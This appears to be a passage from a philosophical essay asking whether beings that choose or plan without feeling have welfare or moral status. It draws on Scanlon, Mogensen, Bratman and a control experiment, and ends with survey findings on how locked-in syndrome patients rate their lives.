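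Smithies's main argument starts from a principle called the resonance constraint. In Peter Railton's version, what is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. To make this plausible, Smithies describes Blobs, passive creatures that drift on the ocean floor. They see things and have simple thoughts, such as that something is red, but they are indifferent to red things and even to their own survival. We can't benefit a Blob by moving red objects closer to it, and Smithies doesn't think we would harm it by destroying it. Chalmers is unsure about a blob that experiences only an occasional brightness, but he thinks a blob with conscious thoughts probably has moral status, and he is inclined to reject the resonance constraint.

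If we accept the constraint, it rules out welfare for Vulcans in two steps. Smithies first claims that a being has welfare only if it has desires or other favourable attitudes that give it justifying reasons to act. He then claims that an attitude can give a being such reasons only by disposing the being to feel pleasure at the thought of what the attitude is about. Vulcans never feel pleasure, so they have no attitudes of this kind, and nothing is good or bad for them.

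The claim about pleasure is the controversial one. Smithies supports it with Radio Man, whose urge to turn on radios gives him no reason to do so. Smithies argues that adding a belief that turning on radios is worthwhile would not help. Without grounds, the belief can't justify anything, and if Radio Man does have grounds for it, the grounds justify what he does and the belief only passes the justification on. According to Smithies, pleasure is different because it can end the chain of reasons. A long walk in the sun to buy beer may appeal to a man because of the thought of the beer, but he can be pleased at the thought of drinking it for no further reason.

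Chalmers answers that the same reasoning would show that beliefs about mathematics need support from something other than beliefs. Philosophers have several familiar ways to avoid that conclusion: some beliefs may be justified without support from others, intuitions may justify beliefs, or beliefs may support one another by fitting together. He sees no reason why these responses should be less available for beliefs about value. In *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025), Andreas Mogensen finds the objection strange coming from Smithies, who has argued elsewhere that believing something is itself some evidence that it is true. Mogensen thinks a judgement of value and a feeling can each make an action sensible.

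Chalmers and Mogensen seem to be right about reasons. If a Vulcan doctor believes, on good grounds, that it is important to cure a sick child, it would be very odd to say that the doctor has no reason to give the child medicine. It hardly matters whether the reason comes from the belief or from its grounds, since the doctor has both.

Yet curing the child may not benefit the doctor. The doctor's reason for acting concerns the child, just as the dutiful visitor's reason concerned his depressed friend. So Smithies may be wrong that Vulcans have no reasons to act and still be right that they have no welfare. Mogensen holds that welfare requires affect, but he thinks a being without welfare could have moral status because it is autonomous.

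Mogensen defends his view of welfare with the example of Stan, a lawyer who sincerely believes that he would be better off living in a small town near his family and friends. His beliefs are coherent, and he knows what living there is like. But the city energises him, and whenever he visits the town he is glum, never smiles and can hardly get out of bed. Mogensen thinks Stan is mistaken about what is good for him.

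That seems right about Stan, but we can't infer much about Vulcans from his case. Stan's judgement conflicts with his feelings, and the town makes him unhappy. A Vulcan who judged that it would be better off in a small town would have no feelings to conflict with that judgement, and would not be unhappy there. Even if feelings overrule judgements when the two conflict, judgements may still count for something when there are no feelings.

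Luke Roelofs, whose view Chalmers and Smithies both discuss, takes a middle position called motivational sentientism. On this view, a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it by presenting it with reasons for action. Pleasures, pains and felt desires do this, and a Vulcan's judgement that a disease is worth curing may too. These states count even if the being cannot act on them, as with a pain it can do nothing about. Roelofs argues that we can take on such a being's reasons by empathising with it, and that it could sincerely ask for our help if it understood the situation. Chalmers considers this view far more plausible than affective sentientism but thinks it may still be too narrow, because it would exclude any pure thinker with no motivation even to think.

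Roelofs's view is about motivation, but it does not make choice sufficient for moral status. Roelofs calls a state motivating only if, from the being's own perspective, some outcome seems attractive or some action seems called for. Causing behaviour is not enough, so a being could make choices without being motivated in this sense. Quinn, who invented Radio Man, also thought that an action makes sense only if the agent believes it leads to something good. Chalmers comes closest to saying that the bare tendency to pursue something is enough. He thinks Radio Man does want to turn on radios and so has some reason to do it, though not an especially good one.

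### What could matter to a being with choices alone

Suppose a being that makes choices but feels nothing sets out to build a bridge. It compares stone with timber, chooses stone, draws up a schedule and starts work. It is aware of the process that led it to choose stone, but at no point did stone seem better to it. When the bridge is half finished, a vandal knocks it down. If this is bad for the being, something that matters to it must have gone wrong.

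The being is conscious of what causes its choices, but that doesn't make those causes matter to it. If we could observe much more of how our own brains produce our decisions, we might find it fascinating, but we probably wouldn't conclude that some pattern of activity in the frontal lobe mattered for its own sake.

It is hard to say why the choice itself, the intention or the plan would matter to the being, when it is indifferent to whether it makes choices and to which ones it makes. The vandal also hasn't taken these away, because it is still true that the being chose stone and drew up a schedule, even though the bridge has fallen.

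The most natural answer is that its objective matters to it, such as a bridge it is building. But the being with choices alone finds the bridge neither attractive nor worthwhile, so it is unclear in what sense losing the bridge would be a loss to it. A human engineer who lost a bridge would have longed to see it standing, or been proud of it, or at least thought that people needed it. Some of the being's plans may not have an objective at all. It might decide to walk round a field in a complicated pattern, with no aim beyond taking the steps. One could reply that something can matter without there being anything it is about, since it seems possible to produce pleasure by stimulating the brain directly, without giving the person anything to be pleased about. But that pleasure at least feels good, and the being with choices alone has no such feeling.

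So little or nothing seems to matter to this being. Heathwood reaches a similar conclusion about his chess player. He thinks people may assume that a being with a goal must benefit from achieving it because they imagine it wanting to win as a human would. The assumption loses its appeal if we picture the being pursuing victory without feeling, like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue.

The comparison with Deep Blue is slightly unfair because Deep Blue presumably isn't conscious, and that alone might explain why we don't think it benefits from winning. The example is more convincing if the player is fully conscious. If we told this player that it had lost, and it noted the result and set up the pieces for another game, we would have no reason to console it.

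There may still be moral limits on how we treat such a being. In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, Willem van der Deijl (2025) argues that every conscious being has moral status, even if nothing in its life is good or bad for it. He imagines Constanze, who has a medical condition that leaves her conscious but makes the total value of her experiences zero for her. If a treatment would let her have good experiences, we would have a reason to give it to her for her own sake. He thinks the same would hold if she had been in that state since birth.

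Van der Deijl doesn't think we can explain this by saying that Constanze has the capacity for welfare. If that capacity requires being able to have good experiences right away, Constanze lacks it. If it is enough that she could have them after treatment, then a frozen human embryo has the capacity too, because although it isn't conscious, it could develop into someone who enjoys life.

Requiring that the relevant parts of the brain be intact does not help either. Van der Deijl describes El, who has to stay awake during an operation. She can take a drug that blocks all good and bad feelings, or doctors can remove the brain centres that produce such feelings and put them back afterwards. Her experience would be the same either way. It would be very strange if she lost her moral status for a few hours by choosing the removal but kept it by choosing the drug.

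Van der Deijl's own explanation is that once there is something it is like to be a being, we can ask how good it is to be that being. Even if the answer is "neither good nor bad", the being has a level of welfare, whereas an unconscious robot has none. Suppose we could either turn the robot into a conscious being with a happy life or give happiness to a conscious being that had never had any good or bad experiences. He thinks it would be unfair to pass over the being that is already conscious.

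This view would give moral status to the being that only chooses, but the being would have the same status if it never chose anything. If choices add nothing to welfare, its best and worst possible lives would both have zero welfare as long as it had no feelings, so its welfare range would be zero. We might have a reason to give it feelings, but we would have no reason to leave its bridge standing for its sake.

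One may also doubt that a being that chooses but feels nothing has a welfare level of zero. Smithies would presumably say that it has no level, much as a stone has no bank balance rather than a balance of zero. Constanze and El don't settle the matter, because they are human and it is hard to think about them without imagining what they would want for themselves if they could feel. It is much less obvious that we owe a cure to a being that has never been able to feel and doesn't think it is missing anything.

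### Whether pursuing a goal is a way of valuing it

All this assumes that a being can plan and choose without judging that anything matters. Functionalists may object that this is impossible, because they hold that what makes something a belief or a desire is its role in producing behaviour and other mental states. Smithies quotes functionalist definitions of desire and belief from Robert Stalnaker. The definition of desire closely resembles Heathwood's account of behavioural desire. On the definition of belief, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

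The being with choices alone gives up other projects for the sake of the bridge, orders more stone when a delivery is late, and guards the site at night, just as we would expect of someone who believed that the bridge mattered. If believing this is simply being disposed to behave in this way, then the being believes it. On that view, a being with choices alone could not exist, and neither could a chess player that pursued victory without believing that winning mattered. Any being that consciously pursued a goal would have at least a minimal belief-like preference, and so might matter at least a little.

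One response is to accept that the being has a belief in this minimal sense but deny that such a belief is enough. In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) discusses the worry that if desires are merely states that combine with beliefs to produce behaviour, then corporations have them. Corporations adopt and pursue aims, and there are good philosophical arguments for taking this description literally. Yet we "do not feel sympathy for Samsung", as Mogensen remarks. Like Heathwood, he concludes that satisfying merely behavioural desires doesn't make anyone better off.

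A corporation presumably isn't conscious, so a functionalist could say that a minimal belief matters only when a conscious being has it. Chalmers makes a similar claim about desire. He allows that zombies may have desires without affect, but his intuition is that such desires are enough for moral status only in a conscious creature. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd has questioned what consciousness adds. He thinks the best answer is that it puts a being in direct contact with things of value. But a zombie could apparently know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble, and plan accordingly. In 2024 Shepherd wrote that he was very tempted to say such a zombie deserves moral consideration too, though he didn't think the arguments settled the matter.

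If Shepherd is right, a being can matter without feelings or even consciousness. But his zombie knows what is valuable and uses that knowledge to plan, so he isn't claiming that choice alone is enough. Neither is Shelly Kagan, who would give moral status to unconscious robots because they are full-blown agents. Kagan's robots have hopes, desires and ambitions as well as plans.

Another, more direct reply to the functionalist is that people often pursue things they consider worthless, as the addict does with his drug. A functionalist must allow for this, and can do so by giving judgements of value a richer role. Someone who judges a thing to be good will usually recommend it to others, defend it against criticism, and change her mind if she learns that it does harm. Since the addict does none of this, a functionalist can say that a being pursues its goals without valuing them if it behaves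 like the addict in these respects but feels no craving.

However, it is difficult to take away so much and still have a being that plans. A builder has to decide whether a stronger bridge is worth the extra cost, and whether to carry on when the ground turns out to be soft. If the being decides consistently, can explain its decisions, and revises them when it discovers a mistake, it is treating some considerations as counting for an option and others as counting against it. It is hard to say what more a judgement of value would involve, other than a feeling. A being that piled up stones according to a fixed scheme, without weighing anything against anything else, could easily lack judgements of value, but it would differ from Radio Man in little more than the number of instructions it followed.

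Anyone who thinks that choice alone is enough for welfare or moral status faces a problem. A being that chooses in a sophisticated way probably has judgements of value, and those could explain why it matters. If a being's choices are so simple that it clearly has no such judgements, we have little inclination to think that those choices make it matter.

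## Whether intentions and plans have weight of their own

It is hard to say what a being with choices alone would lose if its bridge fell down. A defender of choice may reply that we should consider intentions and plans rather than bare choices. People care about making something of their lives, which can take decades, and they need intentions and plans to keep at it that long, because merely wanting a thing or thinking it worthwhile is not enough. If any form of choice matters for its own sake, it is probably intending and planning.

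### What intentions do

Michael Bratman gave the standard account of intentions and plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Suppose Ruth, a nurse in Leeds, has offers from hospitals in Aberdeen and Bristol. As long as she only wants to go to Aberdeen, she may still choose Bristol to live near her sister. Once she intends to go to Aberdeen, she has settled the question and can stop weighing the two. She also becomes less ready to reconsider. She would think again if the Aberdeen ward closed, but not because of one bad weather forecast. Her intention also leads her to look for means, such as a buyer for her flat, and to rule out whatever would not fit, such as a new lease in Leeds. For Bratman, plans are larger intentions. They are usually incomplete, so Ruth can decide to move in June and work out later how to transport her piano.

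Desires need not do any of this. Ruth can rationally want both jobs, and can keep wanting the one she turned down, but she can't sensibly intend to start both on the same Monday. Judgements need not do it either. If she thinks the jobs are equally good, she still has to decide between them. Even if she is convinced that the Aberdeen job is better, she may go a year without deciding.

So an intention is more than a desire or a judgement. That helps to show that choice is a separate type of preference, but Bratman's account explains why planning is useful. People have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, and settling some questions in advance helps with both. This would be true even if carrying out a plan had no value beyond its results.

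Bratman also warned against treating an intention as a reason in its own right. If deciding to do something gave a person a new reason to do it, he could make a foolish act sensible by deciding on it, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Deciding to drive home drunk does not give a man even a slight reason to do so. This is a problem for the view that carrying out plans is good for people simply because the plans are theirs. People normally have reason to pursue what is good for them, so on this view the drunk man would apparently have a slight reason to drive. Someone who holds the view must either accept a little bootstrapping or explain which plans count.

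### Whether achieving a goal benefits anyone

Keller (2004), in *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals*, defends the Unrestricted View, on which achieving any goal makes a life better in one respect, even if the goal is crazy, immoral or self-destructive. He distinguishes this view from two others. On the Instrumental View, achieving a goal benefits people only if its object would be good for them anyway. A hedonist, for example, would say that achieving the goal of a happy life benefits people because a happy life is pleasant. On the Restricted View, achieving a goal is itself good for people, but only if the goal meets some standard, such as being rational or aiming at something of genuine value.

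Keller's example of a bad goal is eating a bowlful of gravel. He agrees that anyone with this goal would be better off failing, but he thinks the man who empties the bowl has gained something, which his injuries greatly outweigh. It is equally difficult to refute or support this by consulting intuitions, because the harm is so large that a small benefit could easily go unnoticed.

Keller also thinks that achieving a goal adds more to someone's welfare the more productive effort they have put into it. This is plausible, but it gives weight to the work rather than the intention. Ruth can intend to learn Norwegian as firmly on the evening she decides to as she does five years later, yet on Keller's view success is worth much more after five years of evening classes. The view would also favour people who can carry out many plans over people whose paralysis lets them carry out only a few, however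 carefully they plan.

T. M. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, defends a version of the Restricted View. He thinks that success in one's rational aims is one of the things that make a life better, where an aim is rational if nothing about it gives a good reason to revise or abandon it. This explains a difference that is a problem for desire theories. A man who merely wishes that a distant star had a certain chemical composition gains nothing if it does. But if he is an astronomer who has spent his life on a theory that this composition would confirm, it is quite natural to say that his life has gone better.

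Scanlon's main argument is that there are more worthwhile things than anyone can pursue. A large part of living as a rational creature is selecting some of them, so it matters which ones a person has made her own. He contrasts this with theories that count what people would desire if they were fully informed. Full information might make him want to speak French. But French would be good for him because of the enjoyment and other benefits of speaking it, and the hypothetical desire adds nothing to these. He thinks an aim that somebody actually has does make a contribution of its own.

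This is probably the best argument for giving choice some weight. However, Scanlon uses "aim" more broadly than a choice-based theory can. He says a man may have the aim of being a good son, and benefit from succeeding, even if he never adopted the aim or consciously formed an intention to pursue it. That seems right, but then the benefit can't depend on an intention of the kind Bratman describes. Instead, the good son has a lasting concern for his parents and a view about how he ought to treat them.

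Another of Scanlon's examples leads to a similar conclusion. A man gives up an ambition he values to help his family. His new life may have more joy and less struggle than the old one would have had, but Scanlon thinks he has made a sacrifice because he will never accomplish what he had hoped to. If Scanlon is right, welfare depends on more than feelings. But the man carried out his decision to help his family, and he chose to give up the accomplishments he misses out on. So the example supports the value of achievement better than the value of getting what one chose.

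As Brad Hooker (2015) explains in *The Elements of Well-Being*, hedonists hold that even the failure of a life project does not in itself make a person worse off, because welfare depends only on how life feels from the inside. One of Hooker's examples of a project is finding out how and why a small child suddenly disappeared. Suppose the child's father devotes his life to this and dies wrongly convinced that he has found the answer. His life feels just as it would have felt if he had been right. Many people will still think that something has gone badly wrong for him, and not only for the child. But besides having a plan, the father longs to know the truth and thinks that nothing else is as important. Either of these could explain why his error matters.

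On the view Raibley (2013) develops in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, it is directly good for people to realise their values knowingly and through their own activity, in proportion to how important those values are to them. To value something, a person must have a stable attitude such as loving, enjoying or desiring it, see that attitude as part of who she is, and let it guide her deliberation. An urge to knock down icicles does not count as valuing. Agency is central to this view, since nobody benefits on it from a hope that she does nothing about. But Raibley also says that valuing is in significant part emotional, so his theory does not support the claim that a plan would matter without any feeling behind it.

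### A dropped plan and a swapped tin

If intentions have weight of their own, it should matter whether a person still has a plan when something happens that would thwart it. Suppose Ruth visits an island for the last time and plants an oak there, planning to pay a boatman to fence it in the spring. On Wednesday she drops the plan because she would rather spend the money on her sister's wedding. She still likes the idea of an oak on the island and thinks it would be a good thing. That same week, deer swim across and eat the sapling, and she never hears about it. The deer thwart her plan if they come on Tuesday, but only a wish if they come on Thursday.

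It is hard to believe that Tuesday is worse for her. In everyday life, the failure of a plan is usually worse for someone who still has the plan than for someone who has given it up. The person who still has it finds out and is upset, loses a deposit, or has turned down other things for its sake. We also tend to assume that people who stick to their plans care more about them. Without these differences, the intention itself seems to contribute nothing, or too little to notice.

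One might object that the oak is too slight a project. Scanlon discusses weightier ones, and he doesn't think it is crucial whether the person still has the aim. In one case, a man devotes many years to a political movement he started and then gives it up. If he was right that it wasn't worth pursuing, its later success doesn't benefit him. But if he was mistaken, and the movement turns out to be of great social benefit, Scanlon is inclined to say that this makes his life better even though he abandoned it long ago. If he has since joined an opposing group and both causes are worthwhile, Scanlon would ask how much time and effort he gave to each and how much he contributed to its success.

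Raibley's theory counts only current values, so it implies that the old movement's success no longer benefits the man. People may reasonably disagree about whether Scanlon or Raibley is right, but neither view gives much support to the idea that intentions have weight of their own. On Scanlon's view, an aim can matter years after the intention has gone. On Raibley's, it stops mattering when the man no longer values the movement, and that change involves his feelings as well as what he is trying to do.

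The example of the dropped plan changes only the intention. We can also look for an intention that nothing else supports. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described an everyday example in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). They say that people choose when they prefer one option to the others, and pick when they have no such preference but would rather take one of the options than none, as when a shopper faces a shelf of identical tins of soup.

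The shopper takes a tin, puts it in her basket and intends to take it home. She acts voluntarily and for a conscious reason, since she wants soup, but no feeling, desire or judgement of hers favours this tin over the one next to it. While she is reading her list, a shelf-stacker stumbles against the basket and accidentally swaps her tin for the one next to it. She now has a tin she did not pick, but this makes no difference to how well her life goes.

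The natural reply is that she only intended to get a tin of tomato soup, and she has one. That is probably the right description of her intention. But she reached for a particular tin, and we describe her intention broadly because we know she cares about the soup and not which tin it comes in. So we are using what she cares about to decide what would count as thwarting her. If she had wanted that very tin, perhaps for its dented lid, she would have lost something in the swap, and she would no longer have been merely picking.

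Tins are trivial, and a choice seems to make more difference when the options are important and neither is better. Imagine a girl who likes the violin and the cello equally and would be equally good at either, but has time for only one. She chooses the violin. Ten years later, losing the use of her violin would be a disaster for her, while the cello means little to her. Scanlon has this sort of case in mind when he says that selecting an aim makes a difference.

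But consider the day after she decides. The school turns out to have no violins left and hands her a cello. If she really does like the two equally and doesn't mind the change, she has lost hardly anything. What would make the later loss a disaster is ten years of practice, her friends in the quartet and her love of the instrument, all of which came after the decision and because of it. Her choice was enormously important, but as a cause. (Some people will feel that the violin was already a little bit hers on the first day. It may be impossible to tell this feeling apart from the suspicion that she was looking forward to it.)

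### Wronging people without harming them

Deer and a clumsy shelf-stacker are useful in these examples because they can't wrong anybody. If a spiteful neighbour had pulled up Ruth's oak, most people would object strongly, and perhaps more strongly if she still had plans for it. They may be objecting to the neighbour's contempt for her rather than to her life going worse, and people easily confuse the two.

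Mogensen relies on Warren Quinn's distinction between the morality of humanity, which requires us to promote the welfare of others, and the morality of respect, which limits what we may do to rational agents because they have the authority to direct their own lives, even imprudently. Suppose you share a house with a vegan and secretly stir meat into her lentil stew, too little for her to detect, because you think she needs the protein. You have wronged her even if you are right about the protein and she never finds out. It makes no difference whether she avoids meat for her health or for moral reasons, or whether you did it for her sake or to give her the strength to look after her sick mother.

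If this is correct, choice can have considerable moral weight without adding anything to welfare. The vegan has a justified complaint about her meal even though it is better for her, and her complaint does not show that the meal harmed her in some hidden way.

One may still wonder why people should have this authority. Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* (1986) begins with people's reasons for wanting outcomes to depend on their choices. Often the reason is instrumental. For example, Scanlon likes to order for himself in restaurants because he is likely to enjoy what he orders. The value of choosing for himself depends on his condition and on the alternatives. He may choose badly if he is drunk or eager to show off his French, and in an exotic restaurant he might eat better if his more sophisticated friends ordered for him.

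Scanlon calls a second kind of value demonstrative. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be more certain to like one she chose, because the present has a special meaning if it reflects his feelings for her and his memory of what she likes. Choice can also have symbolic value. When people normally decide a matter for themselves, denying someone that choice implies that they are incompetent. He might therefore prefer to order his own dinner, even if his friends would order better, to avoid a public display of ignorance. Scanlon concludes that choice is not always valuable merely as a means to outcomes that people want on other grounds.

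These examples are convincing, but they do not show that choice matters apart from people's other attitudes. The husband wants his present to express what he feels. If another man regarded anniversaries as a chore and was relieved when the jeweller picked something, it is hard to see what he would have lost, though his wife might have lost something. The value of choosing can also be negative. Scanlon might prefer that it not depend on him whether his friend or a stranger gets a certain job, because he doesn't want the outcome to reflect how he balances merit against loyalty. Some drivers regard even a brief buzzer reminding them to fasten their seat belts as a significant intrusion on their freedom, while Scanlon finds the loss trivial. This is what we would expect if the value of choosing depends on how much people care about it.

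Merely getting what one would have chosen also has no demonstrative value. If the jeweller, by luck, sent the necklace the husband would have picked, the present would demonstrate nothing about him.

In moral argument, Scanlon replaces a choice's value for a particular individual with a rough standard value. We take it for granted that it is very important for people to decide what they wear and whom they live with, and much less important for them to decide what other people wear, although some may disagree. This seems the right way to think about respect. A woman who doesn't mind whom she lives with still has the right to decide, and an official who assigned her a flatmate would wrong her even if she didn't object.

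Scanlon also uses his three values to explain when the law may restrict people's freedom for their own good. A restriction is likely to seem justified if people who make a certain choice risk a very serious loss, the circumstances make them bad at avoiding it, little demonstrative value is at stake, and the temptation is so common that the law does not single out any group as inferior. Alex Voorhoeve (2008), in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, agrees that we should consider the value of people's opportunities but thinks Scanlon measures it wrongly. He would measure it by the outcomes a person can achieve by choosing and by how likely she is, given her dispositions, to achieve the good ones and avoid the bad ones. On that account, an opportunity to choose is worth little to someone who will predictably misuse it.

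### Paying to stay in control

Economists have tried to measure how much people value deciding for themselves. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran a laboratory experiment in two parts. In the first, a participant called the principal held the right to choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, and could hand that right to another participant, the agent. Effort cost money but raised the project's chance of success. The principal had to state the minimum effort she would require from the agent before giving up control.

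At that threshold, the principal should be indifferent between the gamble she faces if she keeps the decision and the one she faces if she hands it over and the agent makes the minimum effort. In the second part of the experiment, she put a price on each gamble, presented as an ordinary lottery with nobody in charge. If she valued control only for the money it could bring her, the two prices should be equal.

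On average, participants priced the gamble in which they had handed over control about 17% higher than the one in which they had kept it, and a large majority valued control beyond its instrumental benefit. In invented numbers, a typical principal who kept a gamble worth 100 points to her would have exchanged it for one under the agent's control only if that one was worth at least 117. Because the same person priced both gambles, dislike of risk alone can't explain the gap.

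This is good evidence that people want to be in control and will give up money for it, but much weaker evidence that control is good for them in itself. Bartling and colleagues call its value intrinsic, meaning that it goes beyond the monetary outcomes, but it could still depend on feelings and judgements. Participants may enjoy deciding, hate depending on a stranger, expect to be angrier about a loss if somebody else caused it, or think that people ought to run their own affairs. A hedonist, a desire theorist and someone who thinks that judgements matter could each explain the 17% without giving choice any weight of its own.

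Using the experiment to defend choice is also somewhat circular. The participants revealed the value of control by choosing to pay for it. To conclude that control made them better off by the amount they paid, we would have to assume that people's choices measure their welfare, which is what the defender of choice is trying to establish. And if control were valuable in itself, someone who hands over a decision and asks for nothing in return would be making a mistake, like someone who gives away money by accident. It seems more sensible to say that she doesn't care about being in charge.

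### Agency and moral status

Even if plans add nothing to welfare, the capacity to make them might give a being moral status. Delon and Shelly Kagan both think that agency can give moral status to a being that feels nothing. Delon accepts the usual view that all and only beings with welfare have moral status. But he thinks that some things are good or bad for agents because they promote or frustrate their aims, or because they involve planning, deciding, exploring or playing, so an agent that felt nothing would still have interests. The view is attractive partly because we could ask whether an insect or a crab is an agent without first settling whether it is sentient. Delon says the same about robots and AI systems.

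Delon's view requires that it is good for agents to achieve their aims even if they feel nothing about them. The examples of the oak and the tin give us little reason to believe this, and Heathwood denies it. Exploring and playing sound like better examples, but they are hard to imagine without curiosity or fun. Without those, a robot that explores a cave is not obviously better off than one that sits outside.

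Mogensen also thinks that welfare requires feeling, but he instead gives up the connection between welfare and moral status. He describes Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot, and who reflects on what to do and acts accordingly. Her judgements about what is good and right are coherent and fairly accurate, she knows enough about her options and their consequences, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen thinks these conditions are enough for autonomy. None of them requires joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain, and Artemis feels none of these.

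The vegan example is part of his argument that Artemis can be wronged. If people have reasons independent of a housemate's welfare to respect her decisions, they should have the same reasons to respect Artemis. He also appeals to the ethics of killing. It is seriously wrong to kill someone painlessly against her wishes, even if her life is so bad that living longer would not increase her total welfare. Killing a person also does not seem much less wrong because she is old or depressed and so has less to lose. Respect for autonomy would explain both judgments, as well as why it seems monstrous to kill a Vulcan for a trivial benefit.

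Consciousness alone would not explain it nearly as well. Mogensen imagines an animal fixed to the seabed whose whole mental life consists of hearing one low, muffled tone. He is not sure the animal matters more than an unconscious organism growing next to it, and if it does, the difference is surely small.

The main reply is that we owe respect only to beings for whom something is at stake. On one version, we respect people's choices because we respect their views about what would make their own lives go best, and Artemis, who has no welfare, can't have true views of that kind. The vegan housemate is a good counterexample, because she may not be thinking of her own good when she refuses meat. A defender of the reply could say that something is still at stake for her, since she would be horrified if she knew. But suppose she wouldn't be horrified, because she calmly believes that eating animals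 is wrong and feels nothing about it. It still seems wrong to put meat in her stew.

Mogensen may well be right about Artemis. But Artemis, like the calm vegan, has convictions, and it is hard to separate respect for a choice from respect for the conviction behind it. Mogensen's argument therefore does not extend to a being that has only choices.

It is also uncertain whether Artemis must be conscious to have moral status. Mogensen worries that requiring consciousness for autonomy to give a being moral status resembles a prejudice, because the same interference would then wrong some autonomous agents but not others. He tentatively explores the alternative that autonomy itself requires consciousness. An autonomous agent needs justified beliefs about the world, and people with blindsight, who can guess correctly what is in front of them without consciously seeing it, do not seem justified in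 believing it is there. If conscious experience is what justifies such beliefs, an unconscious agent could not be autonomous.

Moral status of this kind would give Artemis fewer claims on us than humans have. Mogensen points out that a person who asks for money to buy food or medicine has a claim on our help, while a person who wants money to give to her church does not, even if she cares more about the church than about eating. If Artemis has no welfare, all of her projects are like the donation to the church. We would wrong her by pulling up an oak she had planted, but we would have no duty to keep deer away from it.

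## Locked-in syndrome and what patients say about their lives

Artemis can carry out her plans but has no feelings about how they turn out. People with locked-in syndrome are nearly the opposite. They may be frightened, amused or in love, and they have opinions about how their lives are going, but they are almost completely paralysed and rely on others for nearly everything they want done. If philosophers have the medical facts roughly right, they can test choice-based theories against these real people instead of invented beings.

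### Causes and forms

The usual cause of locked-in syndrome is a stroke in the pons, part of the brainstem. The nerve fibres that carry signals from the brain to the muscles run through the front of the pons, so damage there can paralyse the limbs, face and throat. If the cortex is unharmed, the patient can still see, hear, feel and think. Blinking and vertical eye movements often survive because the nerve cells that control them lie higher up. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) lists rarer causes, including tumours, infections and ALS.

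Doctors distinguish three forms of locked-in syndrome. In the classic form, the patient cannot speak or move any limb and communicates by blinking or looking up and down. In the incomplete form, the patient can also make some other voluntary movement, perhaps of a finger or the neck. In the complete form, the eyes are paralysed too. Patients can change from one form to another. *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) reports that many people with the classic form regain control of the head, fingers or a foot after intensive rehabilitation, and that some speak again. A group of "locked-in" patients therefore usually includes people who can do more than blink and move their eyes.

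*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) cites a death rate of 87% within four months when a stroke or bleed causes the syndrome. But among patients who become medically stable, 83% live for ten years and 40% for twenty.

ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis) leads to the same condition gradually, by destroying the nerve cells that control the muscles. It kills people within two years on average unless they accept a ventilator and a feeding tube. Those who accept them may later lose their eye movements as well. In *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022) describe a German man, born in 1985, whose doctors diagnosed ALS in August 2015. By the end of that year he could no longer walk or speak. He went on a ventilator in July 2016 and began typing with a device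 that followed his gaze, but a year later he could not hold his gaze steady enough to use it. His family then read his eye movements, taking any movement as a yes and none as a no, until they could no longer tell the two apart.

There is no agreed test for when a patient like him becomes completely locked in. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the usual criterion is whether the patient has any means of communicating. That depends on the available equipment as well as on the patient's body, so a patient classed as completely locked in might be reclassified as ordinarily locked in with a more sensitive device.

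### Communicating by eye

The best-known patient is Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of the French magazine *Elle*, who had a brainstem stroke in December 1995, when he was 43. He could do little more than blink his left eyelid. An assistant recited the alphabet to him, starting with the most common letters in French, and he blinked when she reached the one he wanted. He dictated a memoir this way, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, composing and memorising the passages before she arrived. It came out in March 1997, a few days before he died. The book is funny in places and very sad in others. Bauby cooks elaborate meals in his imagination, and he grieves that he cannot touch his son.

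Many patients without a publisher use much the same method. *Comparison of tactile, auditory, and visual modality for brain-computer interface use* describes a 46-year-old Italian woman, seven years after her stroke, who had sorted the letters into four groups by how useful they were. Her conversation partner read out the groups and then the letters, and she looked up to accept one or down to reject it. Given time, she could say anything this way, but she needed somebody to read out the letters and had no way to communicate on her own.

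Eye-tracking computers let patients type by looking at letters on a screen, which gives them more independence, but not everyone has one. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, brought an eye tracker when they visited 19 locked-in ALS patients at home in Poland. Twelve patients used eye tracking in the interviews, some together with blinking, but only one had it in everyday life. The others could not speak for themselves partly because they had no eye tracker.

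In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients said they were in pain. Most of those 25 did not tell the clinical staff, who could easily mistake their silence for comfort.

### How patients rate their lives

Bruno and colleagues carried out what was then the largest survey of people with long-term locked-in syndrome. In January 2008 they wrote to 168 members of the French patients' association, which Bauby had founded, and asked them to fill in a questionnaire with a relative's or carer's help. Ninety-one replied (54%). The researchers excluded 26 who had not answered all the questions about quality of life. The remaining 65 had been locked in for a median of eight years.

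Each person rated their present life on a scale from −5, the worst period of their whole life, to +5, the best period before the stroke. Patients thus compared their lives with their own past rather than with other patients' lives, which makes it less likely that a high rating meant only "good for someone in my condition". Bruno and colleagues counted ratings of 0 or more as happy. 47 people (72%) were happy, with a median of +3, and 18 (28%) were unhappy, with a median of −4, so at least half of the unhappy group rated their present lives as close to the worst they had known.

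Of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia, four (7%) wished for it. But 58% did not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, and even among the happy, only half wanted to be. Bruno and colleagues admit that this makes the reports of happiness harder to interpret. The reports could still be true, since someone can enjoy his life and not want to risk waking up with further brain damage. But the answers about resuscitation are a reason not to assume that a patient who gave a rating of +3 wants to stay alive in any condition. The low figure for euthanasia is also hard to interpret, because euthanasia was illegal in France and patients often answered through their caregivers.

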